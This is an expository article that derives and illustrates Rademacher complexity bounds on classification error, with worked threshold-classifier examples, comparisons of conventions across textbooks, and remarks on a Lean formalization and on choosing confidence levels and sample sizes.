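# Rademacher complexity bounds for classification error: deriving, computing and checking them on one sample and across source and target samples

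## True error, training error and what a high-probability guarantee says

Rademacher complexity, named after the mathematician Hans Rademacher, measures how closely the functions in a class can match random noise on a set of points. Statistical learning theorists use it to bound how much worse a classifier can do on new data than on its training data. Vapnik and Chervonenkis published the classical bounds of this kind in 1971, using a combinatorial measure of the class. Rademacher complexity entered the field around 2000, and Bartlett and Mendelson (2002), in *Rademacher and Gaussian Complexities*, proved a classification bound that later textbooks restate with small changes of notation. Unlike the combinatorial measures, Rademacher complexity reflects the distribution of the data, and it can be estimated from a single sample.

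A binary classifier h assigns each input x one of two labels, −1 or +1. The 0-1 loss on an example (x, y) equals 1 if h(x) differs from the true label y, and 0 otherwise. Some unknown probability distribution generates the examples, and the true error of h is the probability of a mistake on a new one:

R(h) = P[h(x) ≠ y].

Nobody can compute R(h) without knowing the distribution. Anyone who holds a sample S of m labelled examples can compute the training error, the fraction of the sample that h gets wrong:

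R̂(h) = (1/m) Σᵢ 1[h(xᵢ) ≠ yᵢ],

where 1[·] equals 1 when the statement in the brackets holds and 0 when it does not. Many texts call these two quantities the population risk and the empirical risk. The input need not determine the label. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, use papayas as their example: two fruits of the same colour and softness may taste different, in which case every classifier that sees only colour and softness has some true error.

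Everything below assumes that the m examples are drawn independently from the distribution and that the trainer chooses the class H of candidate classifiers before seeing them. In the running example, x is a real number, m is 10,000, and H contains one one-directional threshold classifier for each real t, which labels x as +1 when x ≥ t and as −1 otherwise. Someone who looks at the 10,000 points, finds that thresholds fit badly and switches to intervals has in effect searched a class that contains both thresholds and intervals.

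### One classifier, chosen before the data

Take a single threshold, say t = 0, and choose it before drawing the sample. Each example is then a toss of the same biased coin, which shows "mistake" with probability R(h), and R̂(h) is the fraction of mistakes in m independent tosses. Its average over all possible samples is exactly R(h). Hoeffding's inequality limits how often it falls well below that average:

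P[R(h) − R̂(h) ≥ ε] ≤ exp(−2mε²).

Setting the right-hand side equal to a failure probability δ and solving for ε gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √(ln(1/δ) / (2m)).

For m = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, ln 20 is about 2.996, and the square root of 2.996/20,000 is about 0.0122. If the threshold at zero misclassifies 8% of the sample, the upper bound on its true error is about 9.2%. The inequality requires only that each loss lie between 0 and 1, so the bound holds for every distribution.

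Mohri et al. (2018), in *Foundations of machine learning*, state the two-sided version, which also limits how far training error can exceed true error. It replaces ln(1/δ) by ln(2/δ), and the margin grows to 0.0136. (Readers who check the arithmetic there should know that the book's coin-tossing example, with 500 tosses and δ = 0.02, prints a margin of 0.048, where the formula gives 0.068.)

### When the sample chooses the classifier

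Training chooses the classifier after the sample is drawn, and the argument for a fixed classifier can then fail badly, as an example from Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David shows. Suppose that inputs fall uniformly over a region of the plane, and that the true label is +1 on half of its area and −1 on the rest. A classifier can memorise the sample by returning the recorded label at each sample point and −1 everywhere else. Its training error is 0. A new point coincides with a sample point with probability zero, so the classifier returns −1 on essentially all new points and is wrong on half of them. Adding Hoeffding's margin to the training error gives an upper bound of 0.0122, but the true error is 0.5. The bound fails on every sample, although with δ = 0.05 it should fail on at most 5% of them.

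The coin-tossing step fails for the memorising classifier. For a classifier chosen in advance, the m loss values are independent and each has mean R(h). The memorising classifier's loss is always 0 at each sample point, because the classifier is a function of the sample, while its mean loss on a new point is 0.5. The same failure can occur without an explicit lookup table. An exercise in the same book asks for a polynomial that behaves identically, and one answer is minus the product of the squared distances from x to the positive sample points. This polynomial is zero at those points and negative everywhere else, so predicting +1 when it is at least zero reproduces the memorising classifier.

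Choosing H in advance does not fix this by itself. For every finite set A of points, let h_A be the classifier that returns +1 on A and −1 elsewhere, and let H consist of all these classifiers. This definition does not depend on the sample. Each h_A has true error 0.5, so for each h_A separately, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees a training error above 0.487 on at least 95% of samples. But for every sample, H also contains the classifier whose A is the set of positive points in that sample, and that classifier has training error 0.

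The example separates two statements that differ only in the order of their words. The pointwise statement is

for every h in H, with probability at least 1 − δ, R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + ε,

and the uniform statement is

with probability at least 1 − δ, for every h in H, R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + ε.

The class of finite-set classifiers satisfies the pointwise statement with ε = 0.0122 and δ = 0.05, but violates the uniform one on every sample. Bousquet, Boucheron and Lugosi (2004) explain in *Introduction to Statistical Learning Theory* that each classifier has its own set of bad samples, on which its training error is misleadingly low. Even if each set is improbable, together they can cover every possible sample.

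Only the uniform statement protects a classifier picked after the sample has arrived. It is a statement about one number, the uniform deviation

Φ(S) = sup over h in H of [R(h) − R̂(h)],

where "sup" (supremum) means the largest value, or the least upper limit if no member of H attains it. If Φ(S) ≤ ε, then the limit holds for all of H at once, and it makes no difference how anyone selects from H: by minimising training error, by stopping a search early, or by preferring a round number for t.

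The probability in the uniform statement is over draws of the sample. Samples of 10,000 on which some classifier in H violates the bound have total probability at most δ. Once the sample and h are fixed, R(h) is a definite number and the inequality is either true or false, so "95%" describes the procedure, not the chance that this h satisfies its bound. Unlucky samples do occur. If 70% of an island's papayas are tasty, a random sample of ten will be all bad about six times in a million.

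For a finite class, the uniform statement follows from Hoeffding's inequality with a modestly larger margin. With N classifiers, the probabilities of the N bad sets add up to at most N exp(−2mε²), so the margin becomes √((ln N + ln(1/δ)) / (2m)). In the running example, a thousand thresholds raise it from 0.012 to 0.022, and a million raise it to 0.029. If the class contains all real thresholds, N is infinite and the formula is useless. But moving t between two neighbouring sample points changes no label, so most of these thresholds are duplicates on the sample. A better measure of the class would depend on how its members label the sample rather than on how many members there are.

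### Random signs

Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026), in *Mathematics of Data Science*, motivate such a measure by splitting the sample at random into two halves and comparing a classifier's error on each. If each example has a sign σᵢ, +1 in one half and −1 in the other, the difference between the two errors is (2/m) Σ σᵢ 1[h(xᵢ) ≠ yᵢ]. If, for most splits, H contains a classifier that does badly on one half and well on the other, then good performance on a sample is weak evidence of good performance elsewhere. The formal definition replaces the split with independent fair coin flips, so the halves are equal in size only on average, and takes the largest value over H.

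For a class F of real-valued functions and a sample S = (z₁, …, z_m), the empirical Rademacher complexity is

R̂_S(F) = E_σ [ sup over f in F of (1/m) Σᵢ σᵢ f(zᵢ) ],

where each σᵢ is −1 or +1 with probability ½, independently of the others, and E_σ averages over the signs while the sample stays fixed. The expected Rademacher complexity R_m(F) is the average of R̂_S(F) over samples of size m. Here too the order of operations matters. The supremum sits inside the average, so the best f may change with each pattern of signs. With the supremum outside, the answer would always be zero, since any single f averages to zero over random signs.

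When F is the class H, σᵢh(xᵢ) is +1 if the classifier matches the random sign at xᵢ and −1 if it does not. The complexity then lies between 0, for a single classifier, and 1, for a class that can match every pattern of signs on the sample. (The definition in Bousquet et al. gives 1 for the latter case, although they print ½.) The general bound adds this complexity and a term that depends on δ to the training error.

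Two points are enough to show the whole calculation. Let x₁ < x₂ and let H be the one-directional thresholds. A threshold at or below x₁ labels the points (+, +), one above x₁ and no higher than x₂ labels them (−, +), and one above x₂ labels them (−, −). No threshold produces (+, −). The table gives the value of ½(σ₁h(x₁) + σ₂h(x₂)) for each choice of signs (σ₁, σ₂) and each of the three possible labellings.

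| Signs (σ₁, σ₂) | Labelling (+, +) | Labelling (−, +) | Labelling (−, −) | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (+, +) | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| (−, +) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (−, −) | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (+, −) | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

The four patterns are equally likely, so R̂_S(H) = (1 + 1 + 1 + 0)/4 = 0.75. This value is the same for any two distinct points. If the points coincide, the labelling (−, +) is no longer possible and the complexity drops to 0.5, so the expected complexity depends on the distribution.

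### Other conventions

From here on, we define Rademacher complexity with the factor 1/m and no absolute value, and we use classifiers with labels −1 and +1. *Rademacher Complexity and VC-Dimension*, a chapter of the textbook by Mohri et al., uses the same conventions. Other texts define Rademacher complexity differently, so a number taken from one text can be wrong by a factor of two or more in a bound taken from another.

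Differences in the leading factor are harmless. A definition with 2/m in front instead of 1/m doubles every value. The lecture slides *Generalization Theory for Deep Learning* omit the factor and divide by the sample size in the bound, so the complexity they define is m times as large.

A definition that takes the supremum of |(1/m) Σ σᵢh(xᵢ)| gives the complexity of H enlarged by the negative −h of each of its members, so the value stays the same if H already contains those negatives. The class of one-directional thresholds does not contain them. For the signs (+, −), the labelling (−, +) gives −1, whose absolute value is 1, and the average over the four sign patterns rises from 0.75 to 1. No fixed factor converts one definition into the other, but for labels ±1 the version with absolute values lies between R̂_S(H) and 2R̂_S(H) + 1/√m.

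Bartlett and Mendelson define complexity with both the factor 2/m and the absolute value, so the two-point thresholds have complexity 2 under their definition, and even a single classifier has positive complexity, about 0.016 at m = 10,000. Their classification bound adds half the expected complexity. It agrees with the bound in the convention used here when H contains its negatives, and is somewhat looser when it does not.

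If the labels are 0 and 1 instead of −1 and +1, each classifier h becomes (1 + h)/2. The constant ½ contributes nothing to the complexity because the random signs multiplying it average to zero. The remaining term is h/2, so the complexity is exactly half of what it was.

| Definition | Relation to R̂_S(H) | Two-point thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| 1/m, no absolute value, labels ±1 | the same | 0.75 |
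| 2/m, no absolute value, labels ±1 | twice as large | 1.5 |
| 1/m, absolute value, labels ±1 | equal if H contains its negatives, otherwise at least as large | 1 |
| 2/m, absolute value, labels ±1 | twice the row above | 2 |
| 1/m, no absolute value, labels 0 and 1 | half as large | 0.375 |

If the complexity is defined with absolute values, the constant does not drop out. Bartlett and Mendelson state that adding a fixed function g to every member of a class raises the class's complexity by at most ‖g‖∞/√m, where ‖g‖∞ is the largest absolute value of g. With the factor 2/m in their definition, the bound should be 2‖g‖∞/√m. For the constant ½ and m = 10,000, this bound is 0.01.

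The same halving applies to the loss class G, which contains the function (x, y) ↦ 1[h(x) ≠ y] for each h in H. This function equals (1 − y·h(x))/2, and multiplying a fair random sign by a fixed label leaves it a fair random sign, so R̂_S(G) = ½R̂_S(H) whatever the true labels are. Adding 2R_m(G) to the training error therefore gives the same bound as adding R_m(H). Adding 2R_m(H) also gives a valid bound, but its complexity term is twice as large as necessary.

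## Deriving the bound from training error to true error

The uniform deviation Φ(S) is the largest excess of true error over training error in H, so by definition

R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + Φ(S) for every h in H,

on every sample. Nobody can compute Φ(S), because it contains the unknown true errors. The task is to find a limit that Φ(S) exceeds with probability at most δ. The proof has two parts, which Abernethy and Chang (2015), in *Rademacher Complexity and Massart's Lemma*, set out compactly in their lecture notes. One part shows that Φ(S) rarely rises far above its average over samples. The other shows that this average is at most twice the expected Rademacher complexity of the loss class G.

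### The uniform deviation stays near its mean

Replace one example in S by another and call the new sample S′. For each h, the true error stays the same and the training error changes by at most 1/m, since only one of the m losses can change, and it can only switch between 0 and 1. If every number in a collection moves by at most 1/m, then so does their supremum. Therefore

|Φ(S) − Φ(S′)| ≤ 1/m.

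This step depends only on the loss lying between 0 and 1. It holds for any two such samples, however they arose.

McDiarmid's inequality, from 1989, converts this kind of stability into a probability bound. Let z₁, …, z_m be independent, and let f be a function of all of them whose value changes by at most cᵢ when only zᵢ changes. Then, for every t > 0,

P[f(z₁, …, z_m) − E f ≥ t] ≤ exp(−2t² / Σᵢ cᵢ²),

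and the same limit applies to the probability that f falls below its mean by t or more. If f is an average of m losses, this is Hoeffding's inequality.

The proof reveals the examples one at a time. Let Zᵢ be the average value of f given the first i examples, so that Z₀ is the mean of f and Z_m is f itself. Given the first i − 1 examples, the possible values of Zᵢ lie in an interval of length at most cᵢ. The reason is that exchanging one value of zᵢ for another changes f by at most cᵢ whatever the later examples are, and independence ensures that the later examples have the same distribution in both cases. A lemma due to Hoeffding states that a variable X with mean zero, confined to an interval of length c, satisfies E exp(sX) ≤ exp(s²c²/8) for every s. Applying the lemma to each step Zᵢ − Zᵢ₋₁ in turn gives

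E exp(s(f − E f)) ≤ exp(s² Σᵢ cᵢ² / 8).

For s > 0, Markov's inequality then gives P(f − E f ≥ t) ≤ exp(−st + s² Σᵢ cᵢ²/8). Setting s = 4t/Σᵢ cᵢ² minimizes the right-hand side and gives the stated bound.

Abernethy and Chang sketch the proof by citing Azuma's inequality for martingales. They use only the fact that each step has absolute value at most c, which is weaker than the fact that it lies in an interval of length c. Azuma's inequality in its usual form would give exp(−t²/(2Σᵢ cᵢ²)) and a margin twice as wide as the one they state.

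For Φ, every cᵢ is 1/m, so Σᵢ cᵢ² is also 1/m. Setting exp(−2mt²) equal to δ shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

Φ(S) ≤ E[Φ(S)] + √(ln(1/δ) / (2m)).

With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the last term is 0.0122, the same as the margin for one classifier fixed in advance. Searching a large class does not increase this term and affects the bound only through E[Φ(S)]. This expectation can be large even when Φ(S) barely varies between samples. For example, the class of finite-set classifiers contains a memorising classifier for every sample, and Φ(S) equals 0.5 on essentially every sample, which makes the training error useless as an estimate of the true error.

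### A second sample and random signs

The mean of Φ still contains the true errors. The standard way to remove them, called symmetrisation, introduces a second sample S′ = (z′₁, …, z′_m), drawn independently of S from the same distribution. This "ghost sample" appears only inside averages, so nobody has to collect it.

Each example in S′ has mean loss R(h), so R(h) is the average of R̂_{S′}(h) over S′, where the subscript names the sample on which h makes its errors. Hence

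Φ(S) = sup_h E_{S′}[R̂_{S′}(h) − R̂_S(h)] ≤ E_{S′}[ sup_h (R̂_{S′}(h) − R̂_S(h)) ].

The inequality holds because the right-hand side lets the best h depend on S′, while the left-hand side must settle on h before averaging. (This is a case of Jensen's inequality.) Averaging over S as well, and writing g for a member of the loss class G, gives

E[Φ(S)] ≤ E_{S,S′}[ sup over g in G of (1/m) Σᵢ (g(z′ᵢ) − g(zᵢ)) ].

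Now exchange z₁ with z′₁. The two are independent draws from one distribution, and both are independent of everything else, so the exchange leaves the joint distribution of the two samples as it was. The average on the right therefore keeps its value, although the first term in the sum has changed sign. The same holds for any set of positions, so any fixed pattern of signs σᵢ can go in front of the terms without changing the average. Averaging over all 2^m patterns changes nothing either:

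E[Φ(S)] ≤ E_{σ,S,S′}[ sup over g in G of (1/m) Σᵢ σᵢ(g(z′ᵢ) − g(zᵢ)) ].

Exchanging records with the ghost sample is the step that most obviously fails for dependent data. If a hospital's sample contains several records from each patient, exchanging a single record separates it from the patient's other records and changes the joint distribution.

The supremum of a sum is at most the sum of the suprema, so the right-hand side is at most

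E[ sup over g in G of (1/m) Σᵢ σᵢ g(z′ᵢ) ] + E[ sup over g in G of (1/m) Σᵢ (−σᵢ) g(zᵢ) ].

Both averages equal R_m(G), since S′ has the same distribution as S, and −σᵢ the same distribution as σᵢ. The result is

E[Φ(S)] ≤ 2R_m(G).

The same argument works with true error and training error swapped, so the mean of sup_h [R̂(h) − R(h)] has the same upper bound. *Quotient EM under Misspecification* (2026) states the inequality in this direction. To bound the absolute difference, it adds the negative of each function to the class and applies the inequality to the larger class. A high-probability guarantee doesn't require the larger class. Bounding each direction separately with failure probability δ/2 gives |R(h) − R̂(h)| ≤ 2R_m(G) + √(ln(2/δ)/(2m)) for all h at once.

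### The two standard theorems

The remaining step is to write the complexity of the losses in terms of the complexity of the classifiers. Because 1[h(x) ≠ y] = (1 − y·h(x))/2 and each −σᵢyᵢ is again a fair random sign, R̂_S(G) = ½R̂_S(H). Averaging over samples gives 2R_m(G) = R_m(H). The labels have dropped out, so the complexity term depends only on the inputs and can be computed from unlabelled points. This identity is specific to the 0-1 loss; for Lipschitz losses, an inequality replaces it.

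Combining the steps gives the expected-complexity bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, every h in H satisfies

R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + R_m(H) + √(ln(1/δ) / (2m)).

The expected complexity R_m(H) is an average over samples from an unknown distribution, so in most problems it has to give way to the empirical complexity of the sample at hand. McDiarmid's inequality applies here too. For each pattern of signs, replacing one example changes (1/m) Σᵢ σᵢg(zᵢ) by at most 1/m, because g takes values between 0 and 1, and so R̂_S(G) also changes by at most 1/m. Write

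u = √(ln(2/δ) / (2m)).

With probability at least 1 − δ/2, R_m(G) ≤ R̂_S(G) + u. Also with probability at least 1 − δ/2, Φ(S) ≤ E[Φ(S)] + u. The probabilities of the two failures add up to at most δ, even though both statements concern the same sample. When both hold,

Φ(S) ≤ 2R_m(G) + u ≤ 2(R̂_S(G) + u) + u = R̂_S(H) + 3u.

This is the empirical-complexity bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, every h in H satisfies

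R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + R̂_S(H) + 3√(ln(2/δ) / (2m)).

One of the three copies of u covers the fluctuation of Φ. The other two cover the fluctuation of the complexity, which enters the bound twice. The 2 in 2/δ comes from splitting the failure probability δ equally between two events.

For m = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the confidence term is 0.0122 in the expected-complexity bound and 0.0407 in the empirical-complexity bound. The running example can use the expected-complexity bound without estimating R_m(H). One-directional thresholds have the same complexity, about 0.0159, on every sample of 10,000 distinct points, and tied points can only lower it, so R_m(H) is at most 0.0159 for every distribution. For a threshold that misclassifies 8% of the sample, the expected-complexity bound limits the true error to 10.8%, compared with 13.7% for the empirical-complexity bound.

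### Origins of the method

Random signs were used in proofs long before anyone proposed computing with them. Koltchinskii's *Rademacher Penalties and Structural Risk Minimization* (2001) traces their use in the study of uniform deviations to papers by Koltchinskii (1981), Pollard (1982), and Giné and Zinn (1984). Random signs simplified the arguments of Vapnik and Chervonenkis, but the final bounds still contained a combinatorial measure of the class. Such bounds hold for every distribution, so they can be far too large for the one that produced the data.

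Koltchinskii studied how to choose among several classes of increasing richness. The usual method adds a penalty for richness to the lowest training error in each class and picks the class with the smallest total. The ideal penalty would be the mean uniform deviation, but this depends on the unknown distribution, so Koltchinskii replaced it with the supremum of |(1/m) Σᵢ σᵢ 1[h(xᵢ) ≠ yᵢ]| for a single random draw of the signs, which one can in principle compute from the sample. Koltchinskii and Panchenko, in *Rademacher processes and bounding the risk of function learning* (2000), also credit Koltchinskii with this use of the signs.

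*Model Selection and Error Estimation*, by Bartlett, Boucheron and Lugosi, starts with a simpler quantity, the maximum discrepancy D̂(S). For even m, this is the largest value over H of the error on the first half of the sample minus the error on the second half. Its mean is also an upper bound on the mean of Φ. To prove this, we take the sum over the two samples S and S′, before introducing any signs, and split it into its first m/2 terms and its last m/2 terms. Each part compares m/2 fresh examples with m/2 others, as D̂(S) does, so the two parts together contribute at most E[D̂(S)].

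No random signs are necessary, and a single run of a training algorithm finds the value. Flip every label in the first half of the sample. If the errors of h on the original halves differ by d, then its error on the modified sample is (1 − d)/2, so the classifier that minimises error on the modified sample maximises d. If the best threshold still gets 49% of the modified sample wrong, the maximum discrepancy is 0.02. The resulting guarantee, which Bartlett and Mendelson state with credit to the earlier paper, is

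R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + D̂(S) + 3√(ln(1/δ) / (2m)).

(They print it with the discrepancy of the classifiers' outputs instead of their errors. The proof needs the errors. For a class of two constant classifiers, the outputs have discrepancy zero on every sample, while the mean of Φ(S) is positive unless all labels agree.)

The discrepancy depends on the arbitrary order of the sample. Bartlett and colleagues then replaced the fixed halves with random signs and averaged over the signs, which gives exactly 2R̂_S(G). They show that true error exceeds training error plus 2R̂_S(G) by more than ε with probability at most 2exp(−2mε²/9). Setting this probability to δ and solving for ε gives the confidence term 3√(ln(2/δ)/(2m)), so their result was already the empirical-complexity bound in different notation.

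The 2 in 2/δ is avoidable. Koltchinskii, following a suggestion by Don Hush and Clint Scovel, applied the concentration inequality once, to the deviation minus twice the penalty. In our notation, this difference is Φ(S) − 2R̂_S(G). It changes by at most 3/m when one example changes, and its mean is at most zero, so the confidence term becomes 3√(ln(1/δ)/(2m)), or 0.0367 in the running example.

Bartlett and Mendelson gave the expected-complexity bound in 2002, under a different convention, and showed how closely expected complexity and mean discrepancy agree. If A is twice the expected complexity of G defined with absolute values, the mean discrepancy lies between A/2 − 2√(2/m) and A + 4√(2/m). At m = 10,000, these limits allow it to be up to 0.028 below A/2 or 0.057 above A. Both margins are larger than the entire complexity term for thresholds, so the comparison helps little in choosing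 between the measures at that sample size.

### How much the bound can lose

The proof of E[Φ(S)] ≤ R_m(H) uses two inequalities, which together make the bound exactly twice as large as E[Φ(S)] when the labels are fair coin flips independent of the inputs. In that case, every classifier has true error ½, and R(h) − R̂(h) equals (1/(2m)) Σᵢ yᵢh(xᵢ). The labels have the same distribution as the random signs in the definition of R_m(H), so E[Φ(S)] = ½R_m(H) for every class H.

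With other labels, the bound can be exact or unrelated to Φ. The finite-set classifiers can match every pattern of signs on distinct points, so R_m(H) = 1 whatever the labels are. They return −1 on almost all new points, so their true error depends only on how often the true label is +1.

| True labels | Mean of Φ(S) | Mean of the largest absolute deviation | R_m(H) |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 everywhere | 1 | 1 | 1 |
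| +1 on half of the area | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| −1 everywhere | 0 | 1 | 1 |

When all labels are positive, the memorising classifier has training error 0 and true error 1. The bound is then tight, so no factor smaller than 2 in E[Φ(S)] ≤ 2R_m(G) would hold for all distributions. When all labels are negative, some classifiers in the class have training error above their true error, but none has true error above its training error. The complexity term is still large, so the bound is loose.

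That last case rules out any general lower bound on the mean of Φ(S) in terms of complexity. A lower bound does exist for the absolute deviation. Koltchinskii gives it for the centred complexity, in which each loss has its mean subtracted:

½ E[ sup_h |(1/m) Σᵢ σᵢ(1[h(xᵢ) ≠ yᵢ] − R(h))| ] ≤ E[ sup_h |R(h) − R̂(h)| ].

The proof reverses the symmetrisation argument. Replacing R(h) by the losses on a ghost sample can only increase the average on the left. Exchanging examples between the two samples then removes the signs, leaving the average of the largest difference between their training errors. This difference is at most the sum of the two training errors' largest deviations from R(h), so its average is at most twice the deviation on the right, and the factor ½ cancels the 2.

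Removing the centring costs little. The centred loss is half the difference between the mean of y·h(x) and its value at the example, and that mean lies between −1 and 1. The random signs themselves have an average of typical size 1/√m. It follows that

R_m(H) ≤ 4 E[ sup_h |R(h) − R̂(h)| ] + 1/√m.

If a class H has expected complexity 0.2 on samples of 10,000, the largest gap between training error and true error in the class averages at least (0.2 − 0.01)/4, or 4.75 percentage points. A large complexity term therefore means that training error is misleading for some classifier in H under this distribution, so the term is not just an artefact of the proof. Bounds that depend only on a combinatorial measure have no such converse, because they must hold for the worst distribution.

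Some of the constants can be reduced when the data are close to symmetric. The factor 2 was unnecessary with coin-flip labels because the centred losses are then symmetric about zero. *Improved Rademacher symmetrization through a Wasserstein based measure of asymmetry* (2016) develops this idea by measuring how far the variables are from symmetry. In a textbook bound on the variance of the supremum, which uses symmetrisation twice, the sharper inequality reduces the coefficient of the mean from 8 to 2.

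The bound loses more tightness because it must cover all of H. The classifier that training returns may have a much smaller gap between training error and true error than the worst member of the class. Suppose that some threshold separates the labels perfectly and the trainer picks one with no training errors. A threshold is unlikely to classify 10,000 examples without an error unless almost no probability lies between it and the perfect one. A direct calculation limits its true error to about 0.0004 with 95% confidence, while the bound's confidence term alone is thirty times larger.

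Koltchinskii and Panchenko addressed this zero-error case with local complexities. A bound on the uniform deviation limits the true error of every classifier that makes no training errors. These classifiers therefore all belong to the smaller class with true error below that limit, and the deviation over this class gives a lower limit. After a few repetitions, the bound is of order (ln m)/m for classes of finite combinatorial dimension, compared with 1/√m from the global complexity. To make the procedure computable, they replaced the unknown deviations with random-sign suprema over classifiers with small training error.

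### Measurability and the machine-checked proof

Every step so far assumes that Φ(S) ≤ ε is an event with a probability. This is true for a countable class of measurable classifiers, but for an uncountable class the supremum may not be measurable. *Rademacher Complexity and VC-Dimension* assumes measurability in a footnote. Koltchinskii restricts the proofs to countable classes and notes that outer probabilities extend them. *Bounding the expectation of the supremum of an empirical process* (2014) defines the mean of the supremum over a class as the largest such mean over its countable subclasses.

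For thresholds, all of these give the same result. Given a real t, a rational number slightly below t produces the same labels on the sample and almost the same true error, so the supremum over rational thresholds equals the supremum over all real thresholds.

For the finite-set classifiers, the result depends on the convention. The classifiers in a countable subclass together label only countably many points of the plane +1. A sample from the uniform distribution misses all of these points with probability one, so every classifier in the subclass labels the entire sample −1. If the true label is +1 on half of the area, the mean of the largest absolute deviation over any countable subclass is about 0.004 at m = 10,000, against 0.5 for the full class. A bound proved under the countable-subclass convention would be correct as stated but would not cover the memorising classifier.

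A computer-checked proof has to settle such questions. Sonoda, Mizuno and colleagues (2025), in *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity*, carried out the derivation in Lean 4, a programming language and proof assistant that accepts a theorem only when every inference checks. The paper appeared at the 2026 conference on Interactive Theorem Proving. It covers symmetrisation, the bounded change from replacing one example, and McDiarmid's inequality, and combines them into one theorem. For a countable family of measurable functions with absolute value at most b,

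P[ largest absolute deviation ≥ 2R_m + ε ] ≤ exp(−ε²m / (2b²)),

where R_m is the expected complexity of the family, defined with absolute values.

Inserting the 0-1 losses directly gives b = 1 and a margin of 0.0245 at 95% confidence, twice the textbook value. Subtracting ½ from every loss leaves the deviations unchanged but lowers b to ½, which returns the margin to 0.0122. The shifted losses are −y·h(x)/2, so twice their complexity is the complexity of H, defined with absolute values. The formal theorem therefore implies a two-sided form of the expected-complexity bound under the absolute-value convention. Replacing the expected complexity with the empirical complexity takes one more application of McDiarmid's inequality.

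Sonoda and colleagues then extend the theorem to uncountable families fᵢ, under conditions that textbooks usually leave implicit:

- The set of indices i has a topology with a countable dense subset (it is separable).
- Around each index, a countable collection of neighbourhoods suffices to describe convergence (the topology is first-countable).
- For each fixed x, the value fᵢ(x) varies continuously with i.
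- One constant b bounds all the functions, each of which is measurable.

Continuity allows the supremum to be taken over a countable dense subset instead of the whole family. The deviation also contains the true mean of each fᵢ, which must vary continuously too. First-countability and the common bound b guarantee this by allowing the use of the dominated convergence theorem. The paper reports finding no ready-made statement of this set of conditions in the standard texts.

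For the 0-1 loss, continuity is the hard condition to satisfy. The label that a threshold t gives to x jumps from +1 to −1 as t increases past x, so thresholds fail the condition under the usual topology of the real line. They satisfy it under a separable, first-countable topology in which the half-open intervals (a, b] are open. Applying the countable theorem to rational thresholds gives the same result more easily. No topology makes the finite-set classifiers satisfy the conditions, since a countable subclass would then have the same supremum as the full class.

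Earlier formal proofs covered narrower cases. As Sonoda and colleagues recount, Bagnall and Stewart verified a bound for finite classes in 2019, and in 2021 Tassarotti and colleagues proved in Lean 3 that threshold classifiers on the line are learnable. The 2021 proof had to show that the training algorithm is a measurable function of the sample, which textbooks tend to assume. A uniform bound largely avoids that difficulty because, however an algorithm selects h, its failures all lie inside the single event that Φ(S) exceeds the limit. Sonoda and colleagues wrote most of their proofs by hand over more than two years. In early 2026, Zhang and colleagues released a large Lean 4 library of the underlying probability theory, including many definitions and proofs generated by an AI system.

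## Choosing the confidence level and the sample size

The confidence term in the empirical-complexity bound is 3√(ln(2/δ)/(2m)). Because the failure probability δ is inside a logarithm, making it much smaller adds little to the term. At m = 10,000, cutting δ from 0.05 to one in a million only doubles the term, from 0.041 to 0.081. The sample size m is under a square root, so halving the term requires four times as many examples.

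To find the sample size for a wanted margin ε, set the term equal to ε and solve:

m = 9 ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

| δ | Confidence term at m = 10,000 | Examples needed for a term of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.041 | 166,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.049 | 238,000 |
| 0.001 | 0.058 | 342,000 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.081 | 653,000 |

These sample sizes leave out the complexity term. For one-directional thresholds, that term is about 1.6/√m, and the complexity and confidence terms together fall to 0.01 at δ = 0.05 with about 321,000 examples. The expected-complexity bound has a smaller confidence term and needs 80,000 examples for the same sum, but it requires a known upper bound on R_m(H).

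The logarithm comes from McDiarmid's inequality; a cruder argument gives a factor of 1/δ instead. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David first use Markov's inequality to show that the true error of the classifier with the lowest training error exceeds the lowest true error in H by at most R_m(H)/δ. For thresholds, this bound is 0.32 at δ = 0.05 and exceeds 1 at δ = 0.01. Combining McDiarmid's inequality for Φ(S) with Hoeffding's for the best classifier gives 0.043 and 0.048 at the same values of δ.

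### Dividing δ between events

When several statements must hold at once, the probability that at least one fails is at most the sum of their failure probabilities, whether or not the failures are independent. Suppose a company retrains a classifier every month on a fresh, independent sample of 10,000 and states a bound each time with δ = 0.05. The chance that at least one of the year's twelve bounds fails could reach 46%. Using δ = 0.05/12 for each bound lowers this limit to 5% and raises each confidence term from 0.041 to 0.053.

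The shares need not be equal. The fluctuation of the complexity counts twice in the empirical-complexity bound, so giving it the larger share helps. But the best split, 0.0345 for the complexity and 0.0155 for the other fluctuation, only lowers the term from 0.0407 to 0.0404.

Authors also differ in whether δ is the total failure probability or each event's share of it. Dekel and Huang (2011), in *Infinite Hypothesis Classes*, assign δ to each of two events and state the bound with the constant 3 and ln(1/δ), at confidence 1 − 2δ. (The formula in their theorem omits the logarithm.) With δ = 0.05, the term is 0.037 at 90% confidence. Reaching 95% confidence requires δ = 0.025, which brings the term back to 0.041. They then replace the average over signs with a single random draw, which adds a third event, raises the constant to 5 and changes the confidence to 1 − 3δ. The term at 95% confidence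 is then 0.072.

### Choosing among several classes

To compare K hypothesis classes, one can fix all K before drawing the sample and apply the bound to each with δ/K in place of δ. All K bounds then hold together with probability at least 1 − δ, so the choice among the classes may depend on the data. At m = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the confidence term is 0.052 for ten classes and 0.069 for a thousand. Someone who instead computes twenty bounds, each at δ = 0.05, and reports the smallest has no guarantee, because the twenty failure probabilities could add up to 1.

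An infinite list of classes H₁, H₂, … leaves no room for equal shares. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David instead give each class a weight w(k), with weights that sum to at most 1, and use δ_k = w(k)δ. They suggest w(k) = 6/(π²k²) or w(k) = 2^(−k). As an illustration, let H_k contain the classifiers on the real line whose label changes at most k times. The confidence terms at m = 10,000 and δ = 0.05 are:

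| Label changes k | Weight 6/(π²k²) | Weight 2^(−k) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.043 | 0.044 |
| 10 | 0.063 | 0.069 |
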